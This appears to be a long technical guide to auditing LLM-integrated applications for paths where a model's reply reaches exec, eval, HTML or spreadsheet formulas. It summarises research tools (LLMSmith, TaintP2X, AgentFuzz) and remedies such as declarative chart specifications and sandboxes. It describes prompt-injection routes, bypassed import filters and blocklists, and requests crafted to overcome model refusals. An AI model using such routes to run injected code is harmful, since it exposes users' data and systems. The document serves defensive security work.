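To list the features, the auditor searches the source code for uses of model providers' libraries, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and of frameworks that call models on a developer's behalf. Many projects wrap these calls in their own function, such as Vanna's `submit_prompt`, so the auditor also searches for every use of that function. The auditor should list retries separately because they can skip checks. In early PandasAI, the import filter checked the model's first attempt but not the code it rewrote after an error.

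Following a reply to its last use means tracing it past the code that parses or cleans it. In Vanna, JFrog's researchers followed the model's reply through two clean-up functions into `exec`. Someone who stopped at the function with "sanitize" in its name would have missed the flaw. A reply can also have more than one last use. Lena's reply appeared in both the customer's browser and the support agent's.

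The auditor can also start from the sinks, searching for `exec`, `eval`, `compile` and functions that start other programs. The search should include less obvious sinks from the earlier cases, such as SymPy's `sympify` and `parse_expr`, numexpr's `evaluate` and pandas' `eval`. If a reply ends up in a web page or spreadsheet, the auditor also looks for code that inserts HTML, draws diagrams or writes formulas into cells. Few teams can read every dependency, so it makes sense to start with those that receive text from the model.

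The auditor records what happens when a developer supplies only the required arguments. By default, Vanna's `visualize` option was on, and PandasAI's `sandbox` option is off. Some paths also need particular data, as vLLM's did, so the auditor records those conditions for the test runs.

### Static taint analysis step by step

Static analysis examines code without running it. Conventional taint analysis starts from what a user types, but it can't follow that data through a model call because no line of the program connects the user's words to the model's reply. Auditors can solve this by treating the reply as the source of tainted data.

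A simplified version of the sales dashboard might contain these lines, with a call to `exec` inside `draw_chart`:

```python
reply = model.ask(prompt)
code = extract_code(reply)
figure = draw_chart(code, table)
```

The analysis then goes as follows:

1. The auditor tells the tool that `model.ask` returns untrusted text and that `exec` is a sink.
2. The tool marks `reply` as tainted.
3. It finds that `extract_code` returns part of its input, so it marks `code` as tainted too.
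4. It looks inside `draw_chart` and finds that the first argument reaches `exec`.
5. It reports the complete path, with the file and line number of each step.

If a function along the path makes the text harmless, for example by converting it to a number, the tool can stop treating it as tainted. But someone has to decide which functions do this, and they can't rely on the functions' names alone.

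The auditor also has to judge whether an outsider can influence the prompt. If the developer wrote all of it in advance, an attacker has no obvious way in. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) proposes a data-flow model for applications that mix natural language and program code.

### LLMSmith's search backward from exec

Tong Liu, who reported the Vanna flaw through Huntr, also led the first systematic search for such paths. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called LLMSmith. The final version, from 2024, includes the Vanna flaw in its results.

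LLMSmith starts at a sink and searches the project's files for the function that contains it. It then finds that function's callers, and their callers, until it reaches a function meant for outside developers. It doesn't check whether the model's text actually travels along this chain of calls, so people have to do that afterwards. Skipping this check makes the tool fast. It processed 11 frameworks, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI, in less than a minute. PyCG, a general tool for mapping function calls, ran out of time on four of them.

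The search produced 51 chains, and the researchers confirmed that 44 could lead to arbitrary code execution. The other seven (13.7%) were false alarms. In some, an attacker couldn't control what reached the sink. Others came from Auto-GPT, which ran the code in a container. An auditor looking for hidden execution should still record cases like Auto-GPT's, because the code runs even if the container limits the damage.

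LLMSmith's misses are harder to count. The 51 chains included eight calls that Python made implicitly, without the code naming the function, and the tool handled six of them. The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed 17, and the findings received 13 CVEs.

Most of these paths were short. Depending on the framework, the average chain had two to six functions across one to three files. A person could have followed most of them by hand, so depth probably doesn't explain why developers missed them.

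Before an audit, it is worth reading a project's old advisories and checking whether newer features repeat the same pattern. The LLMSmith study found that a route for validating code in Langflow 0.2.7 could be made to run that code, which became CVE-2023-40977. This could have served as a warning, because the flaw in Langflow's assistant, published in 2026, also involved validation that ran code.

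Liu, Deng and colleagues also tested 51 finished applications and successfully attacked 17, including 16 where they could run code. They succeeded with 14 of the 24 applications whose source code they could read, but only 3 of the other 27. They attribute the difference to having the source code. This probably overstates how much the source code helped, because they had chosen the 24 for using functions already known to be vulnerable.

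### TaintP2X and the scan of 4,772 projects

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies full taint analysis to the problem. The tool, built on the open-source analyzer Pysa, starts with 236 sinks and 97 functions that return a model's reply. It also uses a language model to recognize wrappers that developers wrote themselves. It then searches forward from the replies and backward from the sinks to find functions where the two searches meet. Finally, the language model discards paths where the whole prompt is fixed or where a filter seems to make the text safe.

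Of 35 known flaws, TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found 7. But the two static tools, TaintP2X and LLMSmith, did almost equally well on hidden code execution, finding 18 and 17 of the 22 code injection flaws. Most of TaintP2X's overall lead comes from database, file and network flaws, which LLMSmith doesn't cover.

The tools also missed different flaws, which is a good reason to use more than one method. Based on the published comparison, the two static tools together would have found 20 of the 22, and AgentFuzz found one of the remaining two, in AutoGPT. The test may overstate how well the older tools perform, since 17 of the 35 flaws came from their own publications.

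For the larger scan, He and colleagues collected 41,266 projects from GitHub and kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 projects, including 74 for code or command injection. The researchers submitted 40 to maintainers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by publication. The other reports may still be right, since some maintainers never reply, but seven is the safer number to quote.

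The tool still raises many false alarms. Before the language model filtered the results, the analysis had found 95 real paths and 168 false ones. After filtering, 78 real and 36 false paths remained, so about a third of the remaining alerts were wrong. The filtering also seems to have removed 17 real paths, though the paper reports only four as wrongly discarded. The paper also doesn't reconcile these counts with its total of 101.

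AnyNode, a component for the image-generation program ComfyUI, shows why it is difficult to rule out paths automatically. A user describes a function in words, the model writes it in Python, and the component checks the code against a list of forbidden names before passing it to `exec`. The list was incomplete, so the researchers could write a file on the host. An analysis tool that assumed every filter was effective would have dismissed this path.

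TaintP2X analyzes only Python code. He et al. acknowledge that it also struggles when a program looks up functions by name or imports code while running, both of which are common in this kind of software.

### AgentFuzz and requests that reach the sink

Fuzzing means running a program with many varied inputs and watching for faults. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to applications that take requests in ordinary language. Its tool, AgentFuzz, targets agents, but the method could also work on a chart feature with a web interface.

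AgentFuzz first uses CodeQL, a code analysis tool from GitHub, to find sinks and the functions that lead to them. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes a request that should make the application call them. AgentFuzz runs the request, measures how close the program came to the sink, and rewrites the request to get closer. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts harmless code, such as a command that prints the number 1, and checks whether that code reaches the sink too.

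The researchers tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source applications containing 828 calls to sinks. It reported 34 new vulnerabilities in 14 of the applications, and all 34 were real. The test took 69 hours of processor time, and model use cost at most $6.90 per application. The researchers then confirmed by hand that all 34 flaws were exploitable, although 14 of the flaws required overcoming the model's instructions or refusals and five required getting around restrictions on the code.

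The figure for missed flaws is less convincing. AgentFuzz reportedly found 97% of the vulnerabilities, but 34 of the 35 on the list used to measure it were its own findings. The researchers also reviewed 83 of the calls that the tool had judged safe and found one that wasn't, in which the application stored text from one request and ran it during the next. If the same rate held for all the calls judged safe, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws, but one case is too little evidence for a reliable estimate. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) applies fuzzing to flaws that span several tools in a workflow.

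On the same 20 applications, LLMSmith found 10 real vulnerabilities, missed 25 and raised 332 false alarms. It did far better on the 11 frameworks. It missed 16 of the 25 because it searched only for `eval`, `exec` and `subprocess.run`. An auditor can avoid this by searching for more functions.

AgentFuzz reported nothing in Vanna or PandasAI, both among the 20. But when He and colleagues ran it on two older versions of Vanna, it found the chart flaw in both. The version or settings may explain the difference, or AgentFuzz's developers may have counted only flaws that weren't already public. A clean fuzzing result isn't a good enough reason to skip reading the code.

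The AgentFuzz paper recommends numexpr's `evaluate` as a safer alternative to `eval` for a calculator. But `evaluate` itself relies on `eval`, so the auditor still has to check numexpr's filter.

### What ordinary scanners catch

Bandit, an open-source scanner for Python, examines the syntax of each file and flags calls such as `exec` and `eval`. A scanner like this should find the call in the source of Vanna, vLLM or verl. But a company that scans only its own dashboard code would get no alert, because the call is in an installed package. Bandit also doesn't trace where the text passed to these calls comes from, so a reviewer has to separate the dangerous calls from the harmless ones.

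CodeQL can trace data through a program, usually starting from inputs such as web requests. It may stop tracking the data at the model call unless someone marks the model's reply as a source. GitHub has been adding checks for language models, but they cover the prompt rather than the reply. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026) announced an experimental Python check for prompt injection in February. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) followed in July with more checks for JavaScript and TypeScript, which treat the prompts sent to models as sinks. The July checks help reviewers find prompts that an outsider may be able to influence, but someone still has to find out where the reply goes.

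Other companies check the model's reply. AWS's *October 2025 change log* (2025) lists a new Python rule for model output that a program processes or displays without enough validation. JFrog says its scanner detects both isolated and integrated prompt injection by recognizing the software kits of most major model providers, and that it shows the reviewer the route from the user's input, but its article gives no error rates. A scanner that recognizes only the providers' own functions might miss some paths. In the TaintP2X study, recognizing developers' wrappers as well raised the number of real paths found from 79 to 95.

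Static scanners have particular trouble with dynamic dispatch, where a program selects which function to call at run time. A line such as `tool.run(text)` might call a weather lookup or a Python interpreter, depending on the model's output. The scanner can treat every tool as a possible target, which creates false alarms, or ignore the link between the call and the tools and miss real paths. Indirect calls like this caused nine of LLMSmith's 25 misses.

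A Python scanner also can't trace a reply after the server sends it to a browser. The code that inserts the reply into the page is usually JavaScript, often in a separate project, and the browser interprets the reply. To catch a flaw like Lena's, a team has to scan the page's code too, then test the page in a browser.

### Replacing the model with a stand-in

A live model is unreliable for confirming a path because it may refuse one request and accept another, or write something different each time. The auditor can replace the model with a small function that always returns the same harmless marker, then check whether the program runs the marker or just displays it.

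For a feature that should return plain text, the marker could be `sum([8, 16, 32])`. The screen should show that text unchanged. If it shows 56, the program must have evaluated the expression, because the stand-in can't do arithmetic.

Other features need more preparation. Vanna calls the model twice, so the stand-in has to return a valid database query first and then chart code containing a line that writes a random word to a log. To reach vLLM's call to `eval`, the stand-in must supply a value whose type the parser doesn't recognize. For verl's grader, both the reference answer and the reply must be matrices. PandasAI's retry runs only if the first piece of code fails. Sending the same marker to every feature would have missed all four paths, so reading the code comes first.

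Ma and colleagues also used fixed replies in their repair tests. They created variations of each test and kept only those that triggered the flaw in the vulnerable version and that the repaired version blocked. An auditor can similarly run the marker on a version known to be vulnerable to confirm that the test works. A test that has never triggered anything might be failing to reach the sink.

The same approach works outside Python with different markers. In a spreadsheet, the stand-in can return `=2+3`, and the auditor checks whether the cell shows 5. On a web page, it can return a word in bold tags. If the word appears in bold, the page interprets at least some HTML, and the auditor still has to find out which tags it allows. To check for picture requests, the auditor can have the stand-in return the address of a picture on their own server, whose log records any visit.

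A stand-in shows what the program would do with a reply containing harmful code, which is what matters for finding the path, though it can't show how often a real model would write such code. All of these tests belong on a separate machine with invented data, since a mistake in the marker would also run.

### Recording execution with Python's audit hooks

A marker may run without producing anything visible. *PEP 578*, a Python design document, describes how to observe this with an audit hook, a function that Python calls when certain events occur, such as compiling text into code or importing a module. The auditor registers a logging hook with `sys.addaudithook`, runs the feature with the stand-in, and reads the log.

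The events cover calls to `exec` and `compile`, and programs started through `subprocess`. A hook receives these events from dependencies as well as the application, so it would have recorded numexpr's use of `eval` even if the auditor had never opened numexpr's source. If the hook also saves the call stack, the auditor can see the path to the sink. AgentFuzz also uses audit hooks to check whether its harmless code has reached a sink.

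The log will contain many harmless events, because Python also compiles and runs code when it imports a module. The auditor can load everything in advance and then search the log for the marker text. A hook only records events in its own Python process, so the log may miss code that the application sends to a browser or a container.

Audit hooks are meant for observing code, not confining it, even though a hook can stop an operation by raising an error. In *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python*, zooba and christianheimes (2019) considered ignoring an event, logging it or aborting, and recommended logging. vstinner (2021) reported that a security competition had built a challenge on audit hooks, apparently misunderstanding their purpose, since the design explicitly excludes using them as a sandbox. The official documentation now excludes this use too, and Python's *Clarify in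 docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* says malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added with `sys.addaudithook`.

### Frontier models as auditors

By 2026, language models had become good at finding many ordinary software flaws. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system in which several model-driven agents identify suspicious code and test it by fuzzing. The system found 36 of 40 flaws in a benchmark and 41 previously unknown ones in 19 open-source projects. Maintainers had confirmed 26 of the new flaws and fixed 23.

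That work covers software flaws in general, so it provides little evidence of how well models find hidden execution paths. The experiment by Ma and colleagues is more relevant because it used recent models on this class of flaw. But it tested whether each model could repair a vulnerability after receiving a description of it. Finding the path without that description could be harder.

The evidence is better for using models to assist with particular steps. In TaintP2X, a model identifies wrappers and judges filters. Three security experts checked 100 of the tool's paths by hand and agreed closely with the model, scoring 0.85 where 1 is perfect agreement. The model was DeepSeek-V3, and newer models may well do better.

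A frontier model could reasonably do the tedious parts of an audit, such as listing every model call or tracing a wrapper through dozens of files. It can also write the stand-in. The test run then provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A team still needs someone responsible for acting on the findings.

### Which method could have reached which case

In the table below, "found", "missed" and "could not analyze" are results from He and colleagues' comparison. The other entries are judgments based on the published accounts. The simple search column assumes someone searches the library's own source for `exec` and `eval`.

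| Case | Simple search | LLMSmith | TaintP2X | AgentFuzz | Stand-in with audit hooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanna.AI charts | Yes | Found | Found | Found | Likely |
| PandasAI 0.8 | Yes | Found | Found | Could not analyze | Likely |
| LangChain's math chain with `exec` | Yes | Found | Found | Could not analyze | Likely |
| LangChain's math chain with numexpr | Only in numexpr's source | Missed | Found | Could not analyze | Likely |
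| vLLM's parser | Yes | Possible | Only with an added source | Possible | Only with an unrecognized type |
| verl's grader | Yes | Possible | Only with an added source | Unlikely | Only with a matrix answer |
| Langflow's assistant | Yes | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Lena and DeepChat | No | No | No | No | Only with a browser test |
| Claude for Excel and Ramp Sheets | No | No | No | No | Only with a spreadsheet test |

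vLLM and verl are difficult for TaintP2X because they run the model themselves. The reply doesn't come from one of the providers' functions on the tool's list, so the auditor would probably have to mark the parser's or grader's input as untrusted. AgentFuzz couldn't analyze LangChain for a different reason. It sends requests to a finished application, and LangChain is a library that other people use to build one.

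The simple search does surprisingly well, but it doesn't show whether a model's reply can reach the calls it finds. In a large project, the reviewer might have hundreds of results to check.

### Questions for a vendor

A buyer usually can't read a product's source code or replace its model. With the vendor's permission, they can try one of LLMSmith's harmless tests, which asks for something a model struggles to work out without running code, such as the hash of a random string (a long value calculated from the text). Twenty of the 51 applications passed by answering at least two of three such questions correctly.

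The test result is only a hint. Newer models can do much harder calculations unaided, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of code execution than it was in 2023. It also doesn't show where any code ran. Two of the applications ran code on the user's side with Pyodide, a version of Python for web browsers. The test could also miss a feature that runs code only when it draws a chart.

The buyer therefore has to ask. "Does the product use agents?" is too vague, because the vendor of a chart feature could truthfully answer no. These questions are harder to answer without checking the code:

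- Which features send a model's reply to anything other than a plain text display? The answer should cover charts, calculations, file exports and automatic checks separately.
- Does any software interpret that reply as Python, SQL, a formula, HTML or a diagram? If so, on whose machine, and with access to which data and passwords?
- Are the limits enforced by code or by instructions to the model? AgentFuzz's makers found that developers often relied on instructions. TaskWeaver, an agent from Microsoft, told its model to reject requests with potential security risks.
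- If generated code runs in a container, what handles the reply before and after? Liu, Zhang and colleagues found applications that isolated their code tool but left vulnerable parsers outside the container.
- Who else opens the reply? Support staff and developers reading logs may see it in software with more access than the customer has.
- Which of these features are on by default, and can an administrator turn them off without losing the rest of the product?
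- Which libraries handle the model's replies, in which versions? The buyer can then look up their advisories, bearing in mind that LlamaIndex refused CVEs for two of its features.
- Has anyone tested the product with a fixed reply in place of the model, and can the vendor share the results? A useful answer names the features tested, the marker used, and what the logs recorded when it reached the program.

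## Removing the execution or containing it

Once an audit has found a hidden execution path, a team can remove it by replacing the generated code with a declarative specification, or contain it by running the code in a sandbox with no passwords and little or no network access. Removal is harder for charts than for vLLM's converter or verl's grader, because generated code can draw things that a fixed program can't.

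### The same bar chart as code and as a specification

Suppose the sales dashboard has a table with one row per sale, and a user asks for "revenue by month". If the feature runs generated Python, the model might reply with two lines:

```python
monthly = table.groupby("month", as_index=False)["revenue"].sum()
fig = px.bar(monthly, x="month", y="revenue")
```

The first line totals the revenue for each month, and the second draws the bars. The program passes both to `exec`, which would also run any other line the model added.

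If the feature uses a declarative specification, the model might reply in Vega-Lite instead:

```json
{
  "mark": "bar",
  "encoding": {
    "x": {"field": "month", "type": "ordinal"},
    "y": {"field": "revenue", "aggregate": "sum", "type": "quantitative"}
  }
}
```

The program reads the specification as JSON, checks it against the schema (the published list of fields and values that Vega-Lite allows), attaches the sales table and passes everything to a drawing library, which adds up the revenue and draws the same bars. The specification has no field for a Python statement. The dashboard can also offer a menu that changes "bar" to "line" without calling the model again.

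### How well VegaChat's specifications work

*VegaChat* (Hostnik and Sokolov, 2026) describes a system built this way at the software company JetBrains. VegaChat sends the model the user's request, the first five rows of the table and some example specifications, then checks the model's reply against the schema. It repairs simple mistakes itself, such as a date in the wrong format, and returns other errors to the model for up to five more attempts.

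It also checks for charts that are valid but empty. If the model filters a table for "JP" when the column contains "Japan", the specification is valid Vega-Lite but the chart shows no data.

The researchers compared VegaChat with LIDA and CoML4VIS, two systems that write Python, running all three on GPT-4o-mini. A second model scored each chart out of 100 for how closely it matched a reference chart and the user's request. Its scores agreed fairly well with human judges' scores (a correlation of 0.71).

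| System | What the model wrote | Score, simpler requests | Empty or invalid | Score, harder requests | Empty or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegaChat | Vega-Lite | 85.1 | 0.3% | 56.7 | 0.8% |
| CoML4VIS | Python for Matplotlib | 81.6 | 2.4% | 52.8 | 14.3% |
| LIDA | Python for Matplotlib | 74.7 | 10.3% | 51.3 | 15.9% |
| LIDA | Python for Altair | 65.8 | 35.1% | 52.0 | 21.4% |

VegaChat's lead on the harder requests is within the margin of error, and CoML4VIS scored higher on them by another method. The large difference in empty charts is also partly unfair, because the other systems had no chance to correct their mistakes. Still, the results don't suggest that users would get worse charts from specifications, at least for the kinds of chart tested. A program can also check a specification against the schema without running it, whereas a Python system usually has to execute its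 code to detect that it fails.

The test left out some of the charts where generating code has an advantage. Hostnik and Sokolov removed six map examples that VegaChat doesn't support, and used only questions about a single table. They also acknowledge that Vega-Lite has a fixed set of data transformations, while Python can perform any. Vega-Lite can sum revenue by month, for example, but it has no operation for grouping customers by similar buying habits. The developer would have to write that calculation in advance and let the model request it by name.

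GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones probably write both formats better. *Flint* (2026) uses 315 questions about public datasets to test a chart language that is simpler for a model to write than Vega-Lite. Flint's advantage over writing Vega-Lite directly was larger for weaker models, so a team with a small, cheap model has the most to gain from a simple format.

Commercial products use specifications too. Google Cloud's *Render an agent response as a visualization* includes sample code that draws a Vega-Lite chart returned by Google's data-question service. In Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the model supplies a chart type, an optional title and the data, and a fixed renderer draws the chart. This prevents code execution in the chart, but a model that supplies the data can copy a number wrongly. A specification that only names columns avoids this error because the program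 takes the numbers from the table.

### Formulas and web addresses inside a specification

A Vega-Lite specification can contain small formulas, such as `datum.revenue - datum.cost`, which subtracts one column from another in each row. According to Vega's *Expression Interpreter*, the underlying library, Vega, evaluates each formula by default by turning it into JavaScript and having the browser create a function from that text, much as `eval` would. Vega first parses the formula and applies its own security checks, so this allows much less than running whatever the model wrote. But a team that has replaced generated Python with Vega-Lite may still have an evaluator in the user's browser.

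The checks have failed before. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-27793* (2025) records that specifications could run unexpected JavaScript in Vega versions before 5.32.0, unless the developer had turned on Vega's optional interpreter. The interpreter goes through the parsed formula and performs each operation itself, without creating any JavaScript. It was about 10% slower on average when first loading a chart, and the delay can be larger for interactive charts, but this is acceptable for most dashboards. The interpreter also works with a content security policy that forbids turning text into code.

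Two later flaws also affected the interpreter. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59840* (2025) and OSV's *CVE-2025-65110* (2026) both concern applications that accept specifications from outside and make certain objects, such as Vega itself, accessible to every script on the page. Developers sometimes do this for debugging. Vega's maintainers have fixed both flaws and advise developers not to expose these objects in production.

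A specification can also name a web address from which to load data. Open WebUI, a chat program that organizations run on their own servers, did not restrict these addresses when it drew Vega charts in conversations. OSV's *CVE-2026-70480* (2026) explains that one user could post a chart that made another user's browser send requests to addresses the first user chose. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3651* attributes the flaw to treating a chart as "trusted authored content". Version 0.11.0 allows only data included in the specification.

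Drawing charts on a server needs the same care, since a server may have more access than a browser. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14896* (2025) describes a Vega conversion function that could request any address, including local file paths, even in safe mode.

A dashboard can avoid most of these problems by accepting only a small part of the language. The model might return two column names, one of five chart types, and either "sum" or "average". The program then checks that the columns exist and builds the Vega-Lite specification itself, using no formulas or addresses from the model. Hostnik and Sokolov also suggest limiting the model to part of the schema, though their reason was that GPT-4o-mini sometimes invented fields.

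### NVIDIA's browser design

NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes a way to keep the generated Python but run it in the user's browser instead of on the company's server. The method uses Pyodide, a version of Python that runs on WebAssembly. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers run in isolation from the rest of the computer.

When a user asks for a bar chart, the server still gets Python from the model. Instead of running the code, the server puts it in a web page with Pyodide and sends the page to the user. The user's browser installs Plotly, runs the code, converts the chart to JSON and displays it. Hostile code may fail because Pyodide lacks a package it needs. If it does run, it can't reach the server's files or another user's session on the server.

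Running the code in the browser costs the operator little because users' own computers do the calculating. NVIDIA considers this lighter than containers or virtual machines and says that prompts need little change. The user has to wait while the browser loads Python and Plotly, and Python usually runs more slowly there. *Bringing Managed Language Support to WebAssembly with External Library Linking* (2026) measured a similar arrangement outside the browser and attributed the slowdown to running one language's runtime inside another.

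The browser's isolation protects the user's computer better than it protects their account on the website. Pyodide lets Python call JavaScript in the page that contains it, so generated code in the dashboard's main page might be able to act with the user's login, as the script in Lena's reply could. The developer should put Pyodide in an isolated frame, with a policy that blocks outside addresses. The company would then need to host Plotly and other packages itself.

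The browser must also receive the data. That's fine if users are charting records they could already open. But if an employee is allowed to see the average salary but not each person's pay, the server has to calculate the average before sending anything.

### What isolation cost Pigment

Pigment sells business planning software with an AI agent called the Analyst. *Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution* (Blondel, Busser and Loisel, June 2026) explains how the company enabled the Analyst to run Python written by an LLM. The Analyst already had fixed tools for a few calculations, and the engineers didn't want to build another for every new kind of question. After a trial, they concluded that the next release wouldn't be viable without code execution. Removing it from a product like this would have meant giving up much of what the company wanted to sell.

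The trial ran on an internal system with no customer data. It used an open-source library, llm-sandbox, that searched the code for forbidden patterns before running it. Checking the code first saved some effort. The model kept adding import lines regardless of the prompt, and each attempt created a container for code that the library then rejected, so the engineers added a simple search for imports before creating the container.

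The pattern checks had the same weaknesses as PandasAI's filters. They could miss a function under another name or an import that happens while the code runs. Pandas, which the Analyst needed, also loads Python's operating system module. Pigment kept the checks to reject code early but did not rely on them for security.

In production, Pigment runs the generated code on separate machines with limits on memory and processing. The code has no network access, passwords or permissions, and can't write to the main file system. Each container handles one execution and is then deleted along with its data, so the next customer's code can't read it. Pigment also uses gVisor. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that gVisor intercepts a program's requests to the operating system. The engineers had only a few weeks until release, so they started with the simpler protections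 and left resistance to the most complex attacks until last.

Starting a container from nothing was slow because adding a machine took more than 30 seconds and downloading the container's software onto it took another 8 to 12. Pigment therefore keeps dummy containers running and replaces one whenever a real request arrives, which cut the average start to one or two seconds. The hosting company bills for the dummies too, and the engineers have to monitor how many they need.

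Containers need little memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that each container in its experiments used about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at peak, so 512 of them took up only 5% of the server's memory. But that share is low partly because the server had 2 terabytes. A small company's monthly bill also depends more on the capacity it reserves than on what the code uses.

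### Vizro-AI's current version

Vizro-AI is the chart tool from the consulting firm McKinsey that openly uses `exec`. In older versions, a single call to `plot()` had the model write the code, ran it and returned the chart. Vizro's *Changelog* calls version 0.4.0, released on 26 January 2026, a complete rewrite.

The new `chart_agent` returns a plan that contains the generated code. According to Vizro's guide to advanced options, a developer can read the code as text through the `code` property, or use `chart_function` to turn it into a working function and draw the chart. The documentation says that `chart_function` uses `exec`. A developer can inspect the code before running it, which was harder with `plot()`, but if an application calls `chart_function` automatically, the code runs before anyone can inspect it.

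Vizro's *API Reference* says that the optional `ChartPlanFactory` "executes the chart code as part of the model validation", so the code runs before the developer receives the plan and can inspect it. Langflow's assistant had the same problem, but Vizro's documentation discloses the execution, and the developer has to choose `ChartPlanFactory`.

The Vizro rewrite kept the restricted `exec` instead of replacing it with a sandbox, so users still have to provide their own isolation. The documentation lists 17 permitted built-in names, including `sum` and `len`, in addition to the permitted packages. Because generated code can still use pandas, Pigment's experience is a good reason to add that isolation, although it doesn't prove that Vizro's restrictions can be bypassed.

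McKinsey has gone further with dashboards. Vizro's *Frequently asked questions* directs users who want a whole dashboard to a separate product, Vizro-MCP, whose documentation describes it as producing "validated configuration output". This comes closer to removing code execution, since a dashboard's layout is mostly a choice among known parts.

### The data inside the sandbox

A sandbox needs data to work on, and each way of supplying it carries risk. Pigment's engineers considered letting the sandbox fetch data from cloud storage, but the sandbox would have needed network access and a key. Instead, a trusted service downloads the data and copies it into the sandbox. This took less than a second for 990,000 rows. For a small table, it added about half a second to an answer that took around 25 seconds in total.

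Snowflake's *Cortex Agent code execution tool (Preview)* (2026) describes a similar division. The agent queries the database outside the sandbox, and the Python code receives only the results. The tool is unavailable when the agent runs with its owner's permissions, so the agent has to run with the permissions of the person asking. This requirement matters because isolating the Python does not restrict the query that runs before it.

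Copying fewer rows and columns into the sandbox also limits the data that hostile code can misuse. If the question is about revenue by month, the sandbox doesn't need customers' names. Cutting off the network stops the code from sending data out directly, but the code's result still goes to the user or back to the model. The code could put a confidential figure in a chart label that a wider group will see. The application should accept only the expected kind of result, such as a table of numbers or a restricted chart specification, and treat any text in it as untrusted.

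Isolation also doesn't make the answer correct. Suppose a supplier sends a spreadsheet with a hidden instruction to leave out late deliveries. The generated code could omit them, and the chart would overstate the supplier's punctuality even though the sandbox worked as designed. A specification could contain the same misleading filter, but because the filter is a named field, the program can always print "Late deliveries excluded" under the chart. With arbitrary Python, the program would have to work out what the code did.

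### Combining the two

Many products could use specifications for ordinary charts and reserve a sandbox for requests that the specifications can't express. Vanna 0.x did nearly the reverse, using its fixed chart rules as the fallback. If specifications came first, most users would get their charts without waiting for a container, and the company could keep fewer containers ready. The team would have to maintain two systems, though, which may be too much for a small product that mainly draws bar and line charts. In that case, the team can reasonably refuse unusual requests.

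After either remedy, the team can repeat the audit's test with a fixed reply in place of the model. After removal, the harmless marker should not run anywhere. After containment, it should run only inside the sandbox, where attempts to read a dummy password or contact a test server should fail. The team should also check that ordinary charts still work, since some patches from the AI repair tools stopped an attack but broke the feature.
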